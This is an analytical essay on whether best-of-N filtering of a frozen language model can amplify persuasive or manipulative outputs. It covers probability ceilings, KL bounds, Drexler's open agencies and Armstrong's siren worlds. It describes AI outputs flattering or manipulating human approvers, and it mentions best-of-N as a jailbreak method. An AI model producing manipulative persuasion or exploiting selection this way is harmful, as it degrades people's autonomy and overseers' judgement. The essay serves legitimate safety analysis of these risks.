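# How far filtering can amplify persuasive outputs from a frozen language model

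## What it means to filter the outputs of a frozen model

A language model generates text partly by chance, so the same prompt can give different answers. Filtering means drawing several answers, keeping one and discarding the rest. Suppose a city official has to decide what to do about a congested bridge. She gives the problem to a planner model, a language model set up to draft plans, and it produces sixteen proposals. She reads them, approves the one she likes best and discards the others. The next week she does the same for a bus depot. The model is called frozen because her choices don't change its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine which text is likely to follow which.

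People have proposed running serious work this way. In *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems*, Eric Drexler argued for "open agencies", in which generative models produce diverse proposals, separate critics help to choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps. He points out that most outputs go to waste in routine operation. His companion essay *Role Architectures* leaves the final choice to people, saying that "choice is a human function", with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain. Part of the appeal is that the official need not trust the model's goals, since she only has to judge the plans. Much then depends on how her judging affects the plans she ends up with.

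### Best-of-N, step by step

The procedure is usually called best-of-N, where N is the number of drafts. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives the current textbook form.

1. The prompt goes in. It fixes the base distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the frozen model produces each possible output for that prompt.
2. The system draws N candidates from that distribution independently. The seventh draft takes no account of the first six, or of what anyone thought of them.
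3. A selector, which can be a person or a scoring model, scores every candidate.
4. The system delivers the candidate with the highest score. Whoever receives it usually never sees the others.

Sixteen candidates per prompt is realistic. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), each of twenty scoring models chose among that many, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 4 to 64 as the typical range.

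The randomness comes in at the second step. A language model builds its text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every possible choice, and a random-number generator picks one. A setting called temperature controls how closely the picks follow those probabilities. At a temperature of 1, which the cultural-awareness experiments used, the generator uses the probabilities unchanged. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely token, so the official would get sixteen near-copies of one proposal, with nothing to choose between. The same experiments set top-p, another common setting, to 0.95, which restricts each pick to the smallest group of likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability and gives all other tokens a probability of zero. The base distribution therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the weights,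 and a phrase that needs a token from outside that group will never appear, however many outputs are drawn.

They also fixed the seed, the number from which the random-number generator starts. Apart from small hardware effects, the weights, prompt, settings and seed together determine all sixteen drafts before the official reads the first one. Her taste affects only which draft she passes on.

Filtering needs both chance variation among the drafts and a selector who favors some of them over others. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about problem-solving, where generating more candidates improves the final answer only if the candidates are sufficiently diverse and the selector is reliable. Something similar should hold for persuasion. The drafts have to differ in how persuasive they are, and the selector has to respond to that difference, whether or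 not she notices it.

Jacobson and colleagues convert each draft's score into the share of fresh draws from the same model that would score lower, which they describe as a win rate. If ties are negligible, win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best of N drafts has an average win rate of N/(N+1). For sixteen drafts that is about 0.94, so the official would prefer her favourite to roughly 94% of further drafts. For thirty-two it is about 0.97, so doubling the number of drafts adds only three percentage points, an example of the diminishing returns that the same paper describes. The win rate ranks the favourite but doesn't measure how much it differs from a typical draft. It could be the same whether the favourite has a better-written opening sentence or is a different kind of document altogether.

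Other selection rules exist, such as taking the first candidate that clears a set bar, but best-of-N is the plain case.

### Preference models

An official can read sixteen proposals about a bridge. Nobody can read sixteen candidates for every reply that a popular chatbot gives, so developers put a preference model in the selector's place: a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. (Much of the technical literature calls it a reward model.)

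*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains how a preference model learns from human judgements. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. In an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgements, the question was whether the model knew who the South African president is. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so it is good to check the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second. The preference model learns from many such pairs to give each answer a score r. The standard assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gaps matter, because adding ten to every score would leave all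 the predictions unchanged. Developers often build the preference model from a pretrained language model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number.

Such data also leave out why an annotator preferred an answer. In the South African example, the winning answer was more accurate, fuller and more courteous, but the label does not record which of these qualities decided the annotator's choice. Liu and colleagues distinguish the learned score from an answer's true usefulness, which nobody observes, and add that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. A preference model's score is best read as a forecast of approval by people similar to its annotators, with the same blind spots.

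### Selection pressure and learned incentives

Suppose the official has a weakness for confident plans. Her choices exert a selection pressure, so the city builds from confident plans, but the model's next sixteen drafts will still contain, on average, as many hesitant ones as before. If an engineer trained the model on the plans she had approved, it would acquire a learned incentive, and its drafts would grow more confident, including those it produced for other people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes both uses of best-of-N. Using it only to choose an answer leaves the model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning on the winners, and then repeating the cycle, changes them.

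The worry about learned incentives is that training may build them into a model. Under the "behavioral selection model" proposed by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, we should expect AI systems to have cognitive patterns, including motivations, that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. The official's choices don't select for such patterns in a frozen model, because her approval never changes the weights. But developers may have trained the model on human approval before freezing it, and Drexler grants in a note to *Role Architectures* that such training could create strong and possibly perverse preferences. Any habits the model picked up from earlier approvers would already be part of the base distribution.

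A toy example shows how the two processes can come apart. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model towards what people approve of. In the comments Sam Marks described a model with three components. Component A tends to give text that is both true and persuasive, B gives text that is true without being any more persuasive, and C gives text that is persuasive without being any more true. Weights α, β and γ, which sum to 1, set the mix. If a, b and c are random draws from the three components, an output has

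- a truth score of T = αa + βb, and
- a persuasiveness score of P = αa + γc.

The selector can measure only P. Filtering for high P also raises T, because some high scores come from high draws of A, which also contributes to T. With normally distributed draws, each extra point of P raises T by an average of α²σ_A²/(α²σ_A² + γ²σ_C²) points, where σ_A and σ_C are the spreads of the two components. That is half a point when A and C have equal weight and equal spread. Training for high P instead changes the weights, moving all the weight to whichever of A and C is more persuasive on average. If that is C, T drops to zero.

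Marks gave the example little weight except to illustrate that training strengthens whatever causes high scores, while filtering responds only to what correlates with them. Paul Christiano replied that the gap depends on the toy example's components competing for a fixed budget. Buck pointed out that training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and that in the ideal case it then ends at the original distribution reweighted towards what the overseer likes. He did not think this was generally worse than best-of-N. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* gives a similar formal result, that with a suitable transformation of the reward, the best-of-N distribution is essentially equivalent to the one RLHF would learn.

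The difference between selection and learning may not be visible in any single answer, but it becomes visible when the filter is removed. The frozen model's outputs then follow its base distribution again, while a trained model retains what it learned.

### The approver and the third party

Filtering can go wrong for two different people, one of whom is the approver. The official may fall for a bad bridge proposal because it opens by praising her judgement, or because it first mentions an absurdly expensive alternative to make its own price look modest. Her approval directly measures how well a proposal persuades her, so the filter lets through whatever moves her, whether sound costings or flattery. In *Role Architectures*, Drexler concedes that selection for appealing behaviour can do harm, and he compares AI systems to domesticated species, which include tobacco as well as corn. He is discussing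 which systems people keep and copy rather than which of sixteen drafts an official signs, but the problem is of the same kind.

The other person is a third party for whom someone else chose the text. Suppose the city decides on a toll, and the official asks for sixteen versions of a leaflet to win over the residents. She picks the one she expects to work. Nobody has measured the residents' reaction, so her approval is a forecast of it, mixed with her own tastes and scruples. The forecast may be poor, since a leaflet that impresses an official can easily bore everyone else. She might also reject the version she thinks would work best because she finds it misleading, in which case her filter removes manipulation instead of adding it. Her approval therefore selects for the residents' response only indirectly. To select on their actual response instead of her approval, the city would have to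 test the versions on them and count signatures.

A chatbot user who sees two answers and clicks on the better one is both approver and reader. When a preference model chooses the answer, the approvers are the annotators who compared other answers earlier, and the user is more like the residents than the official.

### Persuasion, manipulation and danger

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful definitions of persuasion and manipulation. It defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist, which distinguishes it from coercion. Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely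 to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do; it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information; and it does so in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy in deciding, or the quality or integrity of the decision.

This definition suits filtering because it depends on the output and its likely effect, while other accounts require intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on the 2024 account but refers to "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. With a filter, it can be hard to say who did anything deliberately. The official may have liked the leaflet for its clarity without seeing that it plays on fear, and whether a language model intends anything is disputed. Either way, the leaflet can meet all three conditions of the earlier definition.

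El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two forms are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about his body in the same conversation. They also distinguish process harm, which manipulation does to a person's autonomy regardless of the result, from outcome harm, which can also follow from honest persuasion. In their example, someone is persuaded with good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, but the child has an allergy that this person could not have known about.

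Filtering counts as dangerous here if, compared with unfiltered output from the same model, it makes someone materially more likely to be led to a belief or decision that they would reject on reflection. The test of reflection follows Akbulut and colleagues, for whom rational persuasion succeeds only when the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. The nutritious meal is not dangerous persuasion, because the person would have endorsed it after reflecting on everything they could have known. The coach's shaming is manipulative, but it is not dangerous if the client later looks back on how he was won over and stands by the decision. Manipulative text that convinces nobody is not dangerous either, and manipulation does sometimes fail. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, the same researchers found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether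 it changed people's minds or behaviour.

Those who consider filtering fairly safe argue that it can only deliver text that the frozen model already produces occasionally, and that the number of candidates limits how much more often such text is delivered. Critics respond that a selector who favours whatever persuades her may still pick rare manipulative drafts often enough to put someone in danger, in the sense just given.

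## The case that filtering only surfaces what the model already produces

People who consider filtering fairly safe base their case on a difference between the frozen planner model and a human lobbyist. A lobbyist who wanted an official's signature would notice which arguments bored her and come back with better ones, but the model draws its next sixteen drafts from the same base distribution regardless of how she responded to the last sixteen.

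Drexler's open agency model contrasts an open agency with a "unitary agent", a single system that has its own goals, plans in private and then acts on its plans. In an open agency, the goal comes from outside as a prompt, and the plan is a document that people and other systems can read, compare and reject. He adds that the parts of an open agency are divided by role rather than ability, since a very capable model could fill any of the roles. He therefore claims that nothing in the generator works towards getting its drafts approved, even if it could write something manipulative.

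Drexler (2025) gives his reasons in a later essay, *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*. He argues that evolution selected whole organisms for surviving and reproducing, so self-preservation came to underlie everything that animals do. AI developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures for how well the resulting systems perform tasks, not for whether those systems survive. He expects AI systems to show "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply intelligence to a task when someone gives them one. Goal-seeking behaviour can still appear, because the training text is full of people who compete and scheme. Drexler regards this behaviour as a learned, context-dependent pattern that developers can modify, unlike an animal's foundational drives.

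This affects the base rate of manipulative drafts that filtering can select from. If the planner model did seek approval, it could put the same trick into all sixteen drafts, leaving the official no honest draft to choose. If Drexler is right, manipulative drafts should be uncommon, appearing only when something in the prompt, or chance, activates the pattern, though he gives no reason to think they never occur.

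### Drexler's concession

Drexler still sees risks in such systems. In his 2025 essay, besides making the comparison with tobacco, he says a "primary concern" is evolution towards "pleasing humans", with catastrophic consequences for people's agency and judgement. His example is social media, where algorithms did what companies had selected them to do and still caused addiction and polarisation. The same concern applies to the official's choice among drafts.

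In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) distinguishes advice optimised to produce a result from advice optimised to produce a result on condition that the client accepts it. Suppose plan A would save commuters ten minutes a day and an official has a 50% chance of accepting it, while plan B would save seven minutes and she has a 90% chance of accepting it. An adviser scored on the time actually saved expects 5 minutes from A and 6.3 from B, so he should offer B or else oversell A. An adviser scored on the time saved if she accepts should offer A, and he gains nothing by overselling it, because her chance of accepting a plan doesn't change how much time it saves once accepted.

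Best-of-N with the official as selector is on the wrong side of this distinction, because it scores plans only by whether she accepts them and not by what happens after the bridge opens. Drexler's model includes critics who estimate each plan's costs and benefits before she chooses. They would help, but plain filtering on approval doesn't include them. Drexler also warned in 2019 that competition may favour "perversely appealing messages", in the way that news stories written to attract attention are often false.

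The generator's lack of motives is therefore not enough to make the case. Selection might do harm without any motive behind it, so a defender of this view also needs to show some limit on how much harm it can do.

### The N-fold limit

Such a limit exists, and it follows from the fact that the official can only approve a draft that the model has written. Take one particular text y, which the frozen model produces with probability π(y) on each draw. To reach her desk as the winner, y first has to appear among the N candidates. The chance that it appears at least once cannot exceed the sum of its chances on the separate draws, which is N × π(y). Whatever the selector's tastes, then,

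probability of delivering y ≤ N × π(y).

With sixteen candidates, no text can become more than sixteen times as likely as it was.

The same reasoning works for a property, such as being manipulative, that many different texts share. If the property has base rate p, the chance that none of N independent candidates has it is (1 − p)^N. So

probability of delivering an output with the property ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N.

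A selector reaches this ceiling only by picking a candidate with the property whenever there is one. The figures below therefore apply to an official who always picks a manipulative draft when one is available.

| Base rate p | At most, with 16 candidates | At most, with 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% (about 1 in 63) | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% (1 in 62,500) | 0.1% (about 1 in 1,000) |
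| 1 in a billion | 0.0000016% (1 in 62.5 million) | 0.0001% (about 1 in a million) |

Most of the table favors the defender. If manipulative drafts are as rare as one in a million, choosing from sixteen candidates will very rarely produce one, even with the worst possible selector. An even chance of finding one would take about 693,000 candidates. Reading one draft a minute without a break, the official would need more than fifteen months. With a preference model as the selector, the only obstacle is the cost of computing.

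The top row is the exception. When N is 1,000, a property found in one draft in a thousand could appear in 63% of deliveries, so it would no longer be rare in practice.

Filtering amplifies a text most when the selector ranks it above all others. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of each output after selection, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the share of base outputs that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the share that score strictly lower. Best-of-N then delivers y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. For the selector's favourite text, F is 1 and F⁻ is 1 − π(y), so the probability equals the ceiling, 1 − (1 − π(y))^N. With sixteen candidates, a text in the middle of the selector's ranking becomes about two thousand times less likely than before, and the break-even point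 is at about the 83rd percentile. Manipulative drafts become more common only if they tend to rank above that point, so an official who finds flattery slightly off-putting will see less of it with the filter than without.

Research on improving model answers has found the same limit. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that N must be very large to match a better model if the base model gives high-scoring outputs much less probability than the better model does. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a related lower bound for best-of-N and other methods that draw candidates and score them. How well these methods can perform depends on "coverage", roughly the extent to which the base model already gives probability to the outputs the better model would produce. Neither paper is about manipulation, but the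 mathematics doesn't depend on whether the high-scoring outputs are good for anyone.

The limit applies to a single selection on a single prompt. If the system selects one reply out of sixteen twice in a conversation, the ceiling for the whole exchange is 256-fold. An average over all users is also a poor guide to the risk on a particular prompt. Suppose manipulative drafts make up a tenth of the outputs on 1% of prompts and never occur on the others. The overall base rate is one in a thousand, but with sixteen candidates, someone who sends one of those prompts could receive a manipulative answer up to 81% of the time.

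### How far the distribution moves

The N-fold limit applies to one text or one property at a time. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far filtering moves the whole distribution of outputs. To calculate it, we divide each delivered output's probability with filtering by its probability without filtering, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average over everything delivered. A filter that changes nothing has a KL divergence of zero.

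For best-of-N, Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Choosing the best of N candidates raises the log-probability of the winning output by an average of ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.84 for sixteen candidates and 5.91 for a thousand. The first term is the upper limit, since no output can become more than N times as likely. The second term is subtracted because many winners are good but not the best possible. If each single text is very improbable, an output that beats a share u of fresh drafts becomes about N × u^(N−1) times as likely. The logarithm of this is ln N + (N − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/N over the winning outputs, which gives the formula.

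Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound and can be far too high. In their example, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the selector always prefers the same one. The preferred output can at most double in probability, however many candidates there are, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is much closer for long texts, because the model almost never writes the same page twice. If no single text has a probability above one in a million, the bound for sixteen candidates is off by less than 0.0005.

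A KL divergence of 1.84 gives a defender some support, because it means that delivered drafts are, on geometric average, only about six times as likely as they were before filtering. Beirami and colleagues note that researchers want a small divergence because it implies that the model largely keeps its original capabilities. A defender can therefore argue that the official's filtered planner is still recognisably the same planner.

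KL divergence is a weak measure of danger because it averages over all outputs. A filter that only raised the share of manipulative drafts from 0.1% to 1.6% would have a KL divergence of about 0.03, and anyone monitoring only that number could easily miss the change. The N-fold limit is better for questions about rare outputs.

### The 32-bit argument

One commenter on the forum version of Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* argued that selection puts very little information about the selector's preferences into a proposal. A proposal for an advanced task would contain at least kilobytes of text. People need time to read and think about each one, so it would hardly be practical for them to review more than about four billion. Choosing one out of four billion takes 32 bits, so even a selector who reviewed them all would put only four bytes of her preferences into a document thousands of bytes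 long.

The commenter was criticizing Drexler by arguing that selection adds little of value, and suggested giving feedback on pairs of proposals instead, which would convey about two billion bits over the same four billion proposals. Such feedback could affect a frozen model only through the prompt. But the argument also supports the view that filtering is safe. If the official can't make a plan much better for the city through selection, she presumably can't make it much worse either.

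Finding an output with base rate p takes about log₂(1/p) bits of selection, however long the output is, so the document's length is the wrong comparison. A one-in-a-thousand property takes 10 bits, one in a million takes 20, and one in a billion takes 30. Thirty-two bits are enough for every row of the table above, and for anything else with a base rate above about one in four billion. The model supplies the rest of the output's content.

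The argument is stronger when the number of candidates is realistic. Choosing among sixteen drafts provides 4 bits of selection, and choosing among a thousand provides about 10, which is very little for building something intricate. Suppose a leaflet would be devastating if it suited its reader in twenty separate respects, each of which the model gets right half the time by chance. The model would write such a leaflet about once in a million drafts, so sixteen drafts will almost certainly not include it. The best of the sixteen will typically get about fourteen respects right, compared with ten for an average draft. Whether fourteen is enough to do damage depends on how persuasion works, which we can't determine by counting bits. But the bit count does give a reason to doubt that filtering alone will produce finely tailored manipulation that the model would practically never write.

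### When every string is possible

Taken literally, the claim that filtering can only deliver what is already in the model's distribution is true, but it offers little reassurance because that distribution excludes almost nothing under plain sampling. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function that gives every token a nonzero chance, so every string up to the maximum length has a nonzero chance too. Those strings include the best bridge plan anyone could write and the most effective fraud.

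The serious version of the claim is that filtering can only surface text the model produces often enough to appear among the candidates. A passage of 200 tokens in which each token had a one-in-ten chance has a probability of 10^−200, and no feasible number of candidates would make it likely to appear. Defenders of the claim need to be careful with this example, because an ordinary paragraph about bus timetables could be just as improbable, simply because there are so many ways to write one. What matters is the combined probability of all the texts that would have the same effect. That can be tiny when only one text will do, as with a particular sonnet, but there are an enormous number of ways to flatter a city official. Together they might make up a noticeable share of the drafts, even if the model is very unlikely to write any particular one.

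Under truncated sampling, "already in the distribution" does exclude some strings. With top-p set to 0.95, the model can't produce a string that needs a very unlikely token, such as one that ends in sudden gibberish or one whose trick depends on a very strange word.

However, the setting removes only improbable tokens, and manipulation can use common words, as in "As someone with your experience will see at once." When the generator drops some tokens, it redistributes their probability among the rest, making each up to about 5% more likely (a factor of 1/0.95). Over 200 tokens, that could in principle make a surviving passage more than 28,000 times as likely as under plain sampling. The real effect would usually be far smaller, because the dropped tokens often hold less than the full 5% of the probability. Still, truncation can raise the base rate of smooth, conventional manipulation while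 eliminating the bizarre kind. The N-fold limit holds either way, but it applies to the base rate under the settings in use, so a base rate measured with other settings or a different prompt may be badly off.

So the case rests on p being small for the outputs that matter. But rarity alone isn't much protection against someone looking for a particular kind of output. Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers use best-of-N as an effective way to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

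### Whether overpowering text exists

None of these limits caps how powerful a rare text could be. With enough candidates, even a one-in-a-billion text would turn up, and its rarity would offer little protection if it could override the judgement of anyone who read it. There is an argument from evolution that such texts may not exist.

People have always lived among others who wanted their food, labour or loyalty, and anyone whom a stranger could reliably talk out of these would have tended to leave fewer descendants. If a few well-chosen sentences could take over a listener's decisions, speakers would have found and used them, and listeners would have come under pressure to evolve a defence. So there are probably few easy tricks left for a language model to produce by chance. Deliberate attempts to find ways to control people's minds have also disappointed. The CIA's MKUltra programme had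 little to show for its efforts, though it doesn't seem to have been very careful research.

The N-fold limit restricts how often the filter can deliver an extremely persuasive text, and the evolutionary argument adds a limit on how persuasive any text can be. If both hold, drawing a million leaflets gets the city a very good leaflet that residents can still throw away.

The evolutionary argument seems fairly strong for brief contact with a stranger, the situation that would have produced the defences, but it is much weaker where there is trust. Friends and spouses change people's minds over months and years, and selection would not have favoured immunity to them, since listening to people who have proved reliable is mostly a good idea. The official has received accurate costings from the planner model for two years, so it is hardly a stranger. An assistant that somebody consults every day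 could become similarly trusted, and a developer could run a filter on each of its replies.

Natural defences can also fail against things that didn't exist when they evolved. Drexler mentions foods that stimulate the appetite regardless of health. Many people eat more biscuits than they would endorse on reflection, even though biscuits don't override their will. Text that selectors have repeatedly picked for its appeal might work in much the same way.

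The argument addresses only text that takes away a person's ability to resist, but filtering can be dangerous without producing such text. In that example, a draft could sound so certain that the official skips the page of costings and makes a decision she would reject on reflection.

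## The case that filtering is enough to produce dangerous persuasion

Critics of filtering argue that choosing from a large enough set of options can deceive the chooser even when nobody intends it. Stuart Armstrong made this argument in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), several years before large language models existed. In his thought experiment, people choose among whole future worlds, first with a deceiver involved and then without one.

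### Siren worlds

Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. Its builders allow it only to design future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about, and show them to people. If the people approve of a world, the plan goes ahead. The constraints force the AI to do all this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to present.

The people judge each world by what Armstrong calls their inspection criteria. These include their values and all the ways they check a world, such as the yardsticks they use, the first impressions they follow up and the clever schemes they devise to find out what is really going on. However thorough the criteria are, they are far simpler than a whole future universe, so they leave much of it unchecked. The AI can fill the unchecked parts with misery while making the rest as attractive as possible. Armstrong calls the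 result a siren world, and describes one he could imagine falling for. It looks complicated and scary at first, but it rewards closer study, seems to confirm his half-formed ideas about what makes a life worthwhile, and settles all his doubts.

He then removes the evil AI, which was only there to make it easy to see that siren worlds exist. A siren world is a possible world whether or not anyone designs it, just as the combination to a safe exists whether or not a burglar knows it. People who searched through every possible world would eventually find the siren worlds, inspect them and be taken in.

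If this step works, Drexler's point that the generator doesn't aim for approval is much less reassuring, because nothing in Armstrong's second version aims for approval either.

### Marketing worlds

Siren worlds may be very rare, even among worlds that would pass inspection. Armstrong admits that a siren world needs both the suffering and a vast apparatus to conceal it, while a good world doesn't need the apparatus. He therefore adds marketing worlds, which contain no deliberately hidden evil but are the best at passing inspection. He thinks a genuinely good world is unlikely to score highest, because happy people don't constantly announce their happiness in case somebody is watching. In the comments he imagines an outside observer scoring the worlds of two superintelligences on a scale known to both. One superintelligence looks after independently happy people without aggressively compelling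 them, while the other has human-like puppets that it can make do anything or appear to feel anything. The world with the puppets will probably score higher.

Armstrong doesn't think that more checks would solve the problem. If people screen worlds with a summary score, then automated tests, then a brief look, the winner will be the world that does best on all three combined. Similarly, if the city gave the official a checklist, filtering would favour bridge plans that satisfy both her and the checklist. Armstrong's claim concerns the very top of an enormous ranking. It seems too pessimistic for ordinary cases, since the easiest way to satisfy a good checklist is usually to have a good plan.

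### How much search is too much

He advises people to search less, but not to stop searching. He thinks people looking through a thousand random worlds would be very unlikely to find a siren or marketing world. They would also be unlikely to find a good one, and he guesses they would need to search at least a trillion worlds to do so. A bigger search therefore improves the best world on offer but also raises the chance of a seductive one. He also suggests limiting the search to realistic worlds. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future would give 2^25 possible worlds, or about 33 million. That is too few to be likely to include a marketing world, but some should be acceptable because people would pick decisions that matter. The crucial condition is that if the decisions include which AI systems to switch on, none of those systems may itself be optimising for people's approval.

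In reply to a commenter, he gave a made-up example with more extreme numbers, in which one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random search of 10^101 worlds would include about ten acceptable ones and have about a one in 10^19 chance of including a siren or marketing world.

Sixteen drafts look very safe by these standards, but Armstrong's figures are guesses about worlds, and only the comparison between the two base rates carries over to text. Suppose a quarter of the planner model's drafts are good plans and one in a thousand is seductive. Sixteen drafts will include at least one good plan 99% of the time and at least one seductive plan 1.6% of the time. If one in twenty is seductive, the chance of at least one seductive plan rises to 56%.

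### Optimization amplifies

Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, shows how selection changes probabilities by drawing numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single number exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 draws, or 0.003% of the time. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which is the chance of landing more than 4 from the mean in either direction.) The largest of sixteen numbers exceeds 4 about 0.05% of the time, and the largest of a million almost always does. He stresses that any optimisation distorts small probabilities in this way, whether or not there is an adversary.

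His other example shows how more draws can magnify a small difference in what the chooser wants. If someone draws ten numbers uniformly at random from between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499, it will usually be near 0 or near 1, with almost equal chances. The chances are nearly the same if they keep the one furthest from 0.501. With enough draws, however, the number furthest from 0.499 will almost certainly be close to 1, and the number furthest from 0.501 will almost certainly be close to 0.

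The switch depends on the number of draws. With sixteen draws, the number furthest from 0.499 is at the upper end about 52% of the time. With a thousand, it is there 93% of the time, and with ten thousand, practically always. Suppose the official is drawn to both very confident plans and very candid ones, and has an equally slight preference for the confident ones. With sixteen drafts, her preference would barely show, but a preference model that had learned it and chose from ten thousand drafts might pick a confident plan every time. The real numbers could be very different because they depend on the shape of the distribution's extremes.

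### Goodhart's law without an adversary

Armstrong connects marketing worlds with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a stand-in for a goal can destroy the statistical relationship between the two. In the adversarial form, an agent with different goals destroys it, as the evil AI does. In the causal form, the chooser destroys it by intervening. Neither fits a single round of best-of-N very well, because the frozen model may have no goals and the official chooses after all the drafts exist. The other two forms, regressional and extremal, need only selection.

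Regressional Goodhart occurs because an imperfect measure contains noise, so anyone who selects for high scores also selects for noise. Suppose the official's liking for a plan is the sum of its merit and its charm, which vary independently and equally. On average, the best of sixteen plans will be about 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical draft and 1.25 standard deviations more charming. If she could judge merit alone, the plan she chose would on average be 1.77 standard deviations better and no more charming than usual. The filter still helps her, but half of what she likes about the winning plan is charm, and she may well mistake that charm for merit.

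Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes the same effect in estimates of value, where a search over many options selects for upward errors in the estimates. A statistical remedy is to be more sceptical of very high estimates. In the bridge example, the official should be half as enthusiastic about the plan. It would still rank first, but she might not sign it. She would also need to know how much charm varies, and *Goodhart's Curse* warns that a very wide search would find and magnify any large flaw in such assumptions.

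Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between a measure and the quality it stands for no longer holds. Among ordinary bridge proposals, the more confident ones may well be better, because engineers who have done the surveys have more reason to be confident. But the most confident proposal out of thousands might promise an exact completion date four years away, which no competent engineer would do.

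### Persuasion by degrees

Persuasiveness varies by degree, so a more modest version of the argument doesn't need the rare, hypnotic text that talk of siren worlds suggests. One draft includes a compliment to the reader, another passes quickly over a drawback, and another is worded a little more confidently than the evidence allows. If these features make approval more likely, a filter that selects for approval will deliver more of them.

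Suppose one draft in five flatters the official. The N-fold limit offers little protection at that base rate, since an official who always fell for flattery would end up with a flattering plan 97% of the time. Most officials are less susceptible. If a compliment raises her score for a draft by only 0.3 standard deviations, about 29% of the plans she approves will be flattering, compared with 20% without the filter. The amplification factor is less than 1.5, and nobody reading a single approved plan would notice anything strange. But her choices favor flattery every week, as do those of every other official with similar tastes.

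One commenter on Armstrong's post gave a reason to expect the lean to matter more as drafts improve. Across all worlds, those that seem better also tend to be better. Among worlds that already seem very good, this correlation may weaken or even reverse, because real improvements get harder to find near the top while human biases remain about as easy to exploit. The official could face a similar problem if all sixteen plans are competent and differ mainly in their writing.

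In that case, though, she would end up with a competent plan whichever she chose. The same commenter allowed that the best-seeming world could still be very good, although not as good as the best world. A slight lean is dangerous only if the drafts differ in important ways that the official can't see, such as the quality of a traffic forecast she can't check. The modest version is easier to believe than the one with siren worlds, but each choice also does less harm, and a compliment in a plan she would have approved anyway does her no material harm.

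### Objections and replies

One of Armstrong's readers doubted that siren worlds would be more common than worlds run by an AI that genuinely cared about people, since a siren has to both understand human values and conceal its own aims. Armstrong agreed that siren worlds are rare and said they are a threat only because they would score so high. Another reader compared the proportions of good and bad worlds. Armstrong replied that if the searched set contains even one siren or marketing world, that world would win, whatever the proportions. This reply also supports the defenders of filtering, since a small set will probably contain neither kind.

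A harder objection to answer came from a commenter who accepted that the best-looking world would not be the best world, but saw no reason why it should be worse than a random acceptable one. If looks and merit are unrelated among acceptable worlds, choosing by looks amounts to choosing at random, and people should do better than that because they design their criteria to track merit. Armstrong replied that resources are limited. If people want both apples and bananas but ask only for bananas, the world with the most bananas will probably have no apples. His reply works less well for text. A paragraph of praise takes space from the costings, but a two-page plan can easily be both sound and charming. So filtering on approval may well improve the average plan, though it could still make a bad decision more likely when the most charming plan is a poor one.

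A third reader argued that good things tend to come together. If someone asks for a fast, efficient and durable car, the designer will also make it aerodynamic, even though nobody asked for that. Likewise, a free, educated and prosperous society would probably have little crime. Another reader objected that the designer could remove the air instead. Armstrong replied that some worlds may have plenty of two good things, but the world with the most of one need not have much of the other. A search for the world with the fewest abortions might find one with no conceptions, or no people. Such results appear only at the extremes, and choosing among sixteen drafts would rarely reach them.

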